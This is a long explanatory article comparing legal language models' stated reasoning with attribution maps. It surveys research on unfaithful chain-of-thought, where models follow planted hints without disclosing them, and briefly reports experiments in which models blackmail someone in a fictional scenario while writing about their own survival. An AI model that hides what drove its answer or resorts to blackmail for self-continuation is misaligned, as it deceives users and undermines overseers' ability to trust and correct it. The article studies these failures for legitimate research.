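# Comparing Stated Reasoning with Feature Attribution in Legal Language Models

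## Legal prediction models and the two ways of explaining them

Legal natural language processing (legal NLP) uses computer models to read and write legal text such as judgments, statutes and contracts. Some systems generate text, such as summaries of long court opinions, while others make decisions about a text. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) lists several of these decisions, including choosing the right answer to a legal question, ranking past judgments by relevance and predicting a criminal sentence. Research on explaining legal NLP has mostly dealt with decisions. In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues gathered 40 works on the subject and found that most concerned classification, in which a model gives a text one or more labels from a fixed list.

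There are two ways to explain a legal model's prediction. One is to read the reasons the model writes, if it writes any. The other is to calculate how much each part of the case text moved the prediction and show the scores as a heat map over the text. The written reasons and the heat map may well point to different facts, and a lawyer who has read only the reasons would not see the discrepancy.

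### What the models predict

Legal outcome prediction means forecasting a court's decision from the facts of a case. Much of the work in English uses the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments set out the facts in numbered paragraphs, which are convenient to feed to a model. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) released about 11,500 of these cases with their paper *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*. They trained models to predict whether the Court found any violation and, as a harder task, which articles it found violated. Their best model scored 82 out of 100 on the first task and 60 on the second, measured by F-score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms.

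*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) then added rationales, which a study of explanations needs. A rationale is a passage that a person or a method has marked as the ground for a decision. The paper's "silver" rationales are the fact paragraphs that the judges refer to in the ruling. Its "gold" rationales are the paragraphs that a legal expert picked out, in 50 cases, as supporting the applicant's allegations. On average, the silver rationales make up only 24% to 31% of a case's paragraphs. Much of the rest is background, such as where the applicant was born.

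Models are much worse at predicting that a complaint will fail than that it will succeed. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) classifies outcomes by whether the applicant claimed a breach of an article and won, claimed it and lost, or never claimed it. The paper's model had an F-score of 78 for wins and 17 for losses.

"Prediction" is a loose term for this task, because the facts come from the judgment itself, which the Court wrote after hearing both sides, and the judges worked from a much fuller file. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, also found that the older datasets count many inadmissible cases, which the Court never decided on the merits, as findings of no violation. Correcting this reduces the number of non-violations from 3,549 to 652 in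 the 2019 training data, but only from 762 to 726 in the 2021 data. A model that did well on the 2019 data may therefore have partly learned to spot inadmissible complaints rather than predict decisions on the merits. The corrected dataset from Namazov and colleagues has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without.

CaseHOLD tests a skill closer to legal research. A holding is the rule that a court lays down when it applies the law to particular facts, and later litigants can rely on it. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, took passages from US decisions that cite an earlier case, removed the short summary of that case's holding, and asked models to pick it from five options. The wrong options are real holdings from other cases, which the researchers chose because their wording resembles the right one. In one example, the passage concerns the unauthorised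 use of a restaurant's name. The right answer is about a company name confusingly similar to a trademark, and one of the wrong answers is about the government failing to buy insurance. The dataset has 53,137 questions. A law student got 94% right in a human check, while BERT, a general-purpose language model from 2018, had an F-score of about 60.

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests 17 statements against each of 607 non-disclosure agreements. One statement, for example, is that some obligations survive termination. The model must decide whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and must also find the sentences or list items that serve as evidence. An average contract has about 78 sentences and list items, and most answers rest on one or two.

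Other datasets follow the same pattern for other courts. For *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), legal experts read the facts of 1,623 Indian Supreme Court cases, chose which of seven sections of the penal code applied, and highlighted a total of 7,450 passages that made those sections apply.

### Models that give a label and models that give reasons

The older and still common way to do these tasks is to fine-tune a classifier, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled cases. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, used LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on 12 gigabytes of English legal text. The model condenses the case into a single list of numbers. A final layer turns that list into ten scores between 0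 and 1, one for each of ten Convention articles, and the model assigns every article whose score clears a threshold. These scores and the assigned articles are its only output. Chalkidis and colleagues said in 2019 that their own models likewise "provide no justification for their predictions".

These classifiers can also read only a short text at a time, which matters for explaining their predictions. LEGAL-BERT accepts 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 80% of the training cases that El Kacemi and colleagues used are longer. They kept the first 256 tokens and the last 256, so the middle of a long case could not affect the prediction, however important it was in law. Namazov and colleagues avoid this by splitting a case into chunks and combining the results. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026)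 still describes classifiers of this family as the standard choice for legal-understanding tasks of the kind it studies.

Generative models produce text word by word, so they can give reasons along with a verdict. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran seven generative models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on ECtHR cases, CaseHOLD, ContractNLI and a US Supreme Court task. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the test, statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and finish with a verdict in a fixed format.

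Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, recent ECtHR cases on freedom of expression and asked for a legal assessment and a decision. Three senior law students compared the assessments in 22 cases with the Court's own reasoning and rated them highly, with an average mark for thoroughness between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. The decisions were correct 77% to 82% of the time, but answering "violation" in every case would have scored 77%. The quality of the assessments was almost uncorrelated with whether the decisions were correct (0.08). The sample is small and covers only one article of the Convention, but the results suggest that a good legal assessment is not a reliable sign of a correct prediction.

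GPT-5.4 also works through a hidden chain of reasoning before it writes the assessment. The chain averaged 1,700 to 3,550 tokens in these tests, and OpenAI bills for it but does not release it. OpenAI sometimes returns a summary, but with the plainest prompt the summary was empty half the time. Raina and colleagues conclude that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

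### Faithfulness and plausibility

Stated reasoning is the reasons a model writes for its answer. When the reasons come before the answer, they form a chain of thought. This text is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so the reasons can in principle affect it. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer, but it may still correctly describe what did.

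An attribution map gives each word, sentence or paragraph of the input a score for how much it influenced the model's prediction. Researchers calculate the scores from the model's internals or by removing parts of the text and measuring how the prediction changes. The map shows which parts influenced the prediction, but not how. For example, a high score on the year "2008" does not show whether the model used the date to calculate a delay or merely tends to associate older cases with violations.

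*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the standard vocabulary for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, engineers might train a separate text generator to explain a classifier's decisions, using explanations written by people. The generator will learn to sound like a person explaining a decision, but nothing in its training requires its explanations to match how the classifier made its decisions.

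Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people, such as lawyers, to judge an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful to the model, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. The same objection applies to comparing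 explanations with the rationales that lawyers marked in the ECtHR data or with the evidence sentences in ContractNLI. A match shows that an explanation resembles a lawyer's, but not that it describes how the model decided.

Attribution maps can also be unfaithful, because they can misidentify which parts of the text mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg note that using such maps assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. Legal facts often interact. For example, the dates when a lawsuit began and ended are much more informative about delay together than separately. Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

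### Why the two explanations can differ

A legal model may rely on something it would not state as a reason. Legal writing has conventions about what counts as a reason, and a model trained on judgments will tend to follow them regardless of what influenced its verdict. The 2019 experiments by Chalkidis and colleagues hint at such hidden influences. In a police brutality case, one classifier gave the most weight to words that included "concussion" and "bruises", but also "Kharkiv", the name of a Ukrainian city. The researchers then replaced names with general tags throughout the data and retrained the models. Their best model's score dropped from 82.0 to 80.1, and the scores of the other neural models that read the full text barely changed, so place names helped little, if at all.

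A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and an attribution map does not by itself show that the reasons are unfaithful. A model can draw on law it learned in training, which the map cannot score because it is not in the case text. Or two paragraphs may report the same delay, so that either would have been enough for the prediction, and which one gets the higher score is somewhat arbitrary. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a prediction probably has no single explanation in terms of input features.

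The question is whether the stated reasoning identifies the inputs that drove the answer. This is narrower than asking whether the reasoning is legally sound or the answer is correct. A model could reach the right verdict, cite the right article and discuss it competently, but still have based its decision on a place name.

### An example: eleven years in court

Consider an invented case under Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial. Part of that right, as the Council of Europe's *New thematic factsheet on the excessive length of proceedings* explains, is to have one's case examined within a reasonable time. Article 6 is also the commonest label in the data that El Kacemi and colleagues used, attached to 4,704 of 9,000 training cases. The facts are these:

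- F1: The applicant sued in 2008.
- F2: The first hearing came four years later.
- F3: The applicant asked for two adjournments.
- F4: Final judgment came in 2019.
- F5: A well-known NGO represents the applicant.
- F6: The case arose in a named region.

A generative model reads them and predicts "violation" with probability 0.90. Its stated reasoning cites only F2 (the applicant waited four years for a hearing) and F4 (the final judgment did not come until 2019).

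This looks sensible to a lawyer. In a judgment available on the legal research site Lexploria, the Court gives its usual criteria for whether proceedings took too long: the complexity of the case, the conduct of the applicant, the conduct of the authorities, and what was at stake for the applicant. F2 and F4 are relevant to how long the courts took. F5 and F6 fall under none of the criteria, but they might still help a model predict the outcome if NGOs tend to take on strong cases or if the courts of that region are notoriously slow.

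The model's stated reasoning omits the other four facts, which could mean several things. Omitting F1 is probably harmless, because "four years" already presupposes a starting date. Omitting F3 is more serious. Adjournments that the applicant requested count against the applicant, and according to a Council of Europe report on the Court's case law, the applicant's conduct was the only criterion that had led the Court to find no violation where the delay was manifestly excessive. A careful judge would have addressed F3, so the legal reasoning is weak whether or not F3 affected the prediction. A judge would rightly ignore F5 and F6, and leaving them out is accurate if they did not affect the prediction. The stated reasoning would read the same if they did, but it would be misleading if the NGO's name or the region did much to raise the probability to 0.90.

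## How stated reasoning departs from what drives the answer

Stated reasoning can fail to explain a prediction in two ways. It can leave out something that changed the answer. In the invented Article 6 case, this would happen if the NGO's name tipped the model towards "violation" while the reasoning mentioned only the delays. It can also give reasons that had no effect on the answer. This would happen if the model would have predicted a violation whatever it wrote about the four-year wait. The same reasoning can have both faults, but researchers test for them differently. Nearly all the tests use general-knowledge, science or maths questions. The one study below that uses court cases is small and uses synthetic cases.

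### Influences the reasoning leaves out

To show that reasoning omits an influence, researchers need to know that the influence was there, so they usually plant one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example by Turpin and colleagues (2023). Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when B was wrong, they argued for it on other grounds.

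Later studies mostly add a hint to the question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They then calculate a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (answers that switched to the hinted option, with reasoning that acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

*CRoS* (2026), a paper mainly about training models to reason more faithfully, uses a careful version of this test. Its hints always point to wrong answers, and it keeps only questions that the model gets right without the hint, so a switch is probably due to the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing. A legal version could take a case where the model correctly predicts "no violation", add a line saying that a senior lawyer expects a violation, and check whether the prediction flips and whether the reasoning mentions the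 lawyer.

The best-known results for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its 498 questions came from MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size.

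Disclosure rates varied widely with the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt said that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for legal use, because a lawyer's prompt is much more likely to contain an expert's opinion or an earlier draft than a stolen answer key.

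These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. A single figure for how often models disclose what influenced them is therefore not very informative, but every method of counting found a substantial number of omissions.

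Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including newer proprietary ones. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 2.0% of trials for GPT-5.2, 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.7% overall. These figures look much worse than Young's, but they include trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to hide. In one such trial, a tag marked the wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right one without mentioning the tag. Mehta also detected acknowledgements by matching keywords, without checking the matches against human judgement.

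Mehta also tested an obvious remedy, telling the model to report any hints it notices. Models given this instruction reported hints in every trial of the main experiment, but also in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%. A lawyer who asks a model to list everything that influenced it may therefore get a list that is partly made up. The models in both studies date from 2025 or early 2026, so the rates may differ for later models.

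Which text the lawyer reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their chain of thought but only 28.6% of the time in the answer they gave the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the raw chain of thought, the summary that a provider may release instead, and the explanation written for the user. Each step can lose information or add distortions. The GPT-5.4 legal assessments described earlier are explanations for the user, and OpenAI withholds the chain of thought behind them. If Young's pattern holds there, the assessments are the texts least likely to mention an improper influence.

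Models can fail to report an influence even when it appears in their own chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which inserting reasoning into open models' chains of thought dramatically changed their answers. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, the models almost never mentioned it. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions fairly often, but extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

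### How an unmentioned influence works

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that a hint can influence a model's answer without making its stated reasoning visibly bad. They took 40 MMLU problems where a hint had swayed a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and for each they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of that chain, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the old chain the model received, the more often it ended at the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the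 model had seen a hint.

Macar and colleagues also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a different sex or ethnicity. Models almost never mention bias about sex or ethnicity in their reasoning. But the name changed how often the model made certain kinds of remark, and some remarks, such as that the candidate was overqualified, pushed the decision strongly towards "no".

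In the Article 6 case, the NGO's name could work in this way by leading the model to emphasize the four-year wait and omit the adjournments that the applicant requested. Every sentence of the reasoning would then be true and legally relevant, and the delays would have affected the prediction. A lawyer could notice that the adjournments were missing, but could not tell from the text that the NGO's name caused the omission.

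### Reasons that make no difference

The other failure is reasoning that the answer does not depend on. Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard tests in 2023, using Claude models. They cut the chain of thought short, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without its stated reasons, the answer probably did not depend on them. How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied widely between tasks. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144, and still answers 12 after researchers delete that step.

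Deleting a model's reasoning can affect its answers very differently from corrupting it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half the answers flipped for every model on one task, spotting anachronisms. The models could do that task without reasoning, yet they often followed bad reasoning when given it. So if a model changes its verdict when its reasoning is corrupted, that doesn't show it needed the original reasoning.

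Editing a model's chain of thought can also understate how much the reasoning affects the answer. Macar and colleagues put models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into the chain of thought that might discourage it. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains had little effect, and the models often ignored or overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So when a handwritten edit leaves the answer unchanged, the reason may only be that the edit didn't fit what the model would have written there.

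### Resampling one step at a time

A gentler method is to let the model rewrite one sentence and see where the new reasoning leads. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use this to measure how important each sentence in a chain of thought is. They keep everything before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place. They do the same without it, so that the model writes something else at that point, and keep only the continuations where the replacement differs in meaning. They then compare the two sets of final answers:

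importance of sentence S = D<sub>KL</sub>( answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays )

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose that the Article 6 model predicts "violation" in 90% of continuations when it writes that the applicant waited four years, and in 60% when it writes something else. The importance of the sentence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the 60% were 88%, the importance would be about 0.002, and the sentence would have almost no effect on the prediction.

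Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of thought on ten hard maths problems, using one 14-billion-parameter model. A few sentences, which they call thought anchors, had a disproportionate effect. These typically set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step. Calculations mattered less because an earlier choice of plan had often determined them.

A model can also restate an idea a few sentences after researchers remove it, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was gone from the whole chain of thought. In the blackmail scenario, four reasoning models wrote sentences about their own survival that read like a motive. These sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The legal equivalent would be a verdict that prominently cites a principle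 but would have been the same without it.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, the reasoning is likely to be a justification written afterwards. Researchers look for this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the final answer, from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

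Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's answer from its activations just before the reasoning began. The probes' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the four tasks and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped accuracy most. The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction the probe associated with the opposite answer. This often flipped the answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The same intervention rarely flipped the answers of a reasoning model, so this result may apply mainly to small models not trained to reason.

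Large reasoning models also commit to answers early, but how early depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the chain of thought, it compared a probe's prediction with that of another language model that had read only the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the other model could infer it from the text. On the harder GPQA questions, both predictors started near chance and improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU, but only 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

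Some decisions form very late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and abstaining. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe did no better than a classifier that saw only the text. The probe's score then jumped to 0.976 at the end. If legal prediction follows the same pattern as these other tasks, a model is more likely to give reasons that played no part in its verdict when the case is routine than when it is contested.

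A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting its next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a small model puzzles with several possible answers and trained probes at the point where it was about to mention a wrong one. The probes identified the option the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to detect than the option about to be named. This confusion is especially likely in legal reasoning because it usually discusses both outcomes. Just before a model writes that the government would argue there was no violation, a probe might detect "no violation" even if the model will go on to find one.

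A probe may also detect what the model has already written. When Li and colleagues used probes to detect steps in a model's reasoning about software security, a classifier given only the text did about as well. They therefore removed the probe's direction from the model's activations, which changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the direction affected the answer, but the margin is not large.

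### Thought anchors and probes in court cases

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied several of these methods to law in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. They had Claude write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, and asked versions of DeepSeek-R1 for a verdict of "guilty" or "innocent". In one case, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's flat. Anything over 28 grams creates a presumption that he meant to sell it, but he says he bought in bulk for his own use.

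The researchers resampled sentences in the 18 cases where the verdict varied most from run to run. Replacing some sentences had little effect, while replacing others produced swings of 40 to 100 percentage points. The important sentences mostly stated facts of the case, whereas in maths they were plans and second thoughts. The researchers suggest that a verdict depends more on gathering many facts than on choosing a strategy. If this holds more widely, it makes stated reasoning easier to compare with attribution maps, which score facts but cannot represent plans.

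Inserting "VERDICT:" after each sentence of the reasoning showed whether the model leaned towards guilt or innocence at that point. In the cocaine case, it moved towards guilt after a sentence about the quantity and the paraphernalia, then back towards neutral after one giving the defendant's innocent explanation for his scale and bags. In some cases the leaning switched between guilt and innocence partway through, and it could shift even in the last few sentences. The best probe correctly predicted which way the model leaned for 95% of sentences in cases outside its training data. These verdicts therefore appear to have followed the written reasoning at least some of the time. But much of the analysis used cases chosen because the verdict was unstable, which is where reasoning is most likely to matter. In a clear case, the model may well settle on a verdict earlier.

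JeaniceK and colleagues also deleted sentences from the indictment and measured the effect on the reasoning. The sentences in the reasoning most affected were those that restated the deleted fact. This shows that the model repeats the evidence, but not that it uses the evidence to reach its verdict.

Different measures of importance picked out different sentences. The model's attention to a sentence correlated only weakly with the effect of resampling it (0.23), and the researchers saw "very little overlap" between the measures in general. However, they judged the overlap by eye and used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but an 8-billion-parameter one for deletion, so the difference between the models may explain the result. They contrast their result with "high correlation" in the original maths study, but Bogdan and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.20 between resampling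 and blocking attention to a sentence, which they consider substantial because the two measures capture partly different things. Even so, whether a sentence or fact is found to have "mattered" depends on the method, and a mismatch between stated reasoning and one attribution map might disappear with another.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about what this evidence implies for stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought counts as an explanation only if someone has checked it by other means. For it to be faithful, in their view, the conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and the text must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They also ask that the reasoning be sound by the standards of the field, though they allow that a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

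Some researchers doubt that current language models can reliably state the reasoning that drives their answers, because a model computes many things in parallel while a written explanation gives a single sequence of steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it describes carrying the one. Their review of 1,000 papers on chain of thought found that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how a model works, including three of the 13 papers on law and finance.

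Zaman and Srivastava (2025) responded to an earlier version of that paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text has to compress what the model did, so leaving out the hint does not show that the stated reasons are false. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint failed to mention it. They then ran other tests on those chains. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so in those cases the reasoning influenced the answer even though it omitted the hint.

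Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Suppose the Article 6 model gives "violation" a probability of 0.40 when the case doesn't mention the NGO. They would leave the NGO out but paste in the reasoning the model wrote when the NGO was there. If the probability rises to 0.70, the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, is 0.30. They would then add the NGO but keep the original reasoning. If that gives 0.60, the direct effect is 0.20. With the professor's hint, they found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three of their tasks, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. They found similar effects in several tests of two larger models.

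This is good evidence that such reasoning often helps produce the answer, and it fits the gradual nudging that Macar and colleagues observed. But it does not resolve the complaint about omission. Even if the delays in the example helped produce the prediction, the reader would still not know that the NGO's name had led the model to emphasise them.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity. But the chance of at least one mention can only rise with more samples. If each chain independently had a 5% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give a 56% chance of at least one mention. For hints hidden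 in metadata or formatting, extra samples made little difference in the small models. They see this contrast as evidence for their reading, but it could also mean that the models almost never mention those hints. A lawyer would also normally read only one opinion, not all 16.

The automatic judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the hint mentions it reported in the chains were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the ellipsis test on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. None of their tasks involved law. Barez and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

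A short legal opinion shouldn't have to list everything that influenced the decision. No judge does this, and nobody would object if the Article 6 model left out the date of the lawsuit. Zaman and Srivastava are right that such an omission is not a sign of unfaithfulness. But leaving out the NGO's name would be serious if the prediction would have been different without it, because the losing party could object to that influence, but only if the opinion discloses it. Mentioning the NGO would take half a sentence, so brevity doesn't justify leaving it out.

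Hint tests are well suited to finding such omissions if they count only cases where the hint changed the answer. They don't test the reasons that the opinion does give. A model could disclose the NGO's influence and still cite a four-year wait that made no difference to its prediction. Checking those reasons requires changing them and seeing whether the verdict changes too, as Sadhu and colleagues do with the legal authorities that models cite.

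## How an attribution map of a legal text is computed

Most attribution methods compare the model's prediction on the full text with its prediction when part of the text is missing. They differ in how they remove text and in how they divide credit among parts that jointly affect the prediction. These choices can change which paragraph of a case looks most important.

### Deleting one part at a time

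The simplest method is occlusion. A researcher deletes one part of the text, runs the model again and records how far the probability of its answer falls:

occlusion score of part *i* = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without part *i*)

Suppose deleting F5, the sentence about the NGO, lowers the Article 6 model's probability of "violation" from 0.90 to 0.775. F5 then scores 0.125. If deleting F3, which is about the applicant's adjournments, raises the probability to 0.925, F3 scores −0.025, so it counted against a violation. A case with *n* paragraphs takes *n* + 1 runs.

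Occlusion can count the joint effect of two facts twice when the facts depend on each other. For example, a reader needs both F1 (the applicant sued in 2008) and F4 (final judgment came in 2019) to know that the case took eleven years. Suppose that F1 alone adds nothing to the probability, F4 alone adds 0.025, and the two together add 0.075. Deleting F1 then lowers the probability by 0.05, and deleting F4 lowers it by 0.075. These drops sum to 0.125, although the pair added only 0.075, because both drops include the 0.05 that the facts add only in combination.

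### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. Imagine adding the facts to an empty file in random order and noting how much each one changes the probability when it arrives. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of facts that leaves out fact *i*, |S| is the number of facts in the set, and v(S) is the model's probability given only those facts. F1 adds 0.05 only when it comes after F4, which happens in half of the orders, so its value is 0.025. F4 adds 0.025 in half of the orders and 0.075 in the other half, so its value is 0.05. If each of the other four facts has the same effect in every order, the full map is as follows.

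| Fact | Shapley value | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| F1: sued in 2008 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| F2: first hearing four years later | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| F3: applicant asked for two adjournments | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| F4: final judgment in 2019 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| F5: well-known NGO | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| F6: named region | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.45, the difference between the model's probability with all six facts (0.90) and with none (0.45). *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) relies on this property for a score called CC-SHAP, which compares the inputs' contributions to an answer with their contributions to its explanation. Shapley values are also equal for facts that contribute equally, and zero for a fact with no effect.

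The map shows that the NGO and the region (F5 and F6), which the stated reasoning left out, together contribute 0.225, the same as the two cited facts, F2 and F4, combined. Without F5 and F6, the model would still predict a violation, but with a probability of 0.675.

The drawback is the number of model runs required. Six facts make 64 possible sets, and each further fact doubles the number. An average ContractNLI contract has about 78 sentences and list items, so it would need about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> runs. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of sets. For a text of *p* tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank use 2*p* + 1 sets.

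LIME, another common method, also deletes random groups of parts, but it fits a linear regression to the results:

p(answer) ≈ w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>z<sub>n</sub>

Each z is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weights w are the scores. LIME usually gives more influence to versions close to the full text, so its score for F1 would fall between the Shapley value and the occlusion score. The standard software uses 5,000 versions of each text. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) cut this to an average of 183 for single sentences from film reviews, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes through OpenAI's paid interface.

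### Methods that use the model's internals

Integrated gradients needs the model's weights. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a gradient measures how much the output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. A single gradient can mislead, because a model that is already nearly certain may barely react to a small change in even a decisive word. Integrated gradients therefore starts from an uninformative baseline *b*, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and adds up the gradients along the way:

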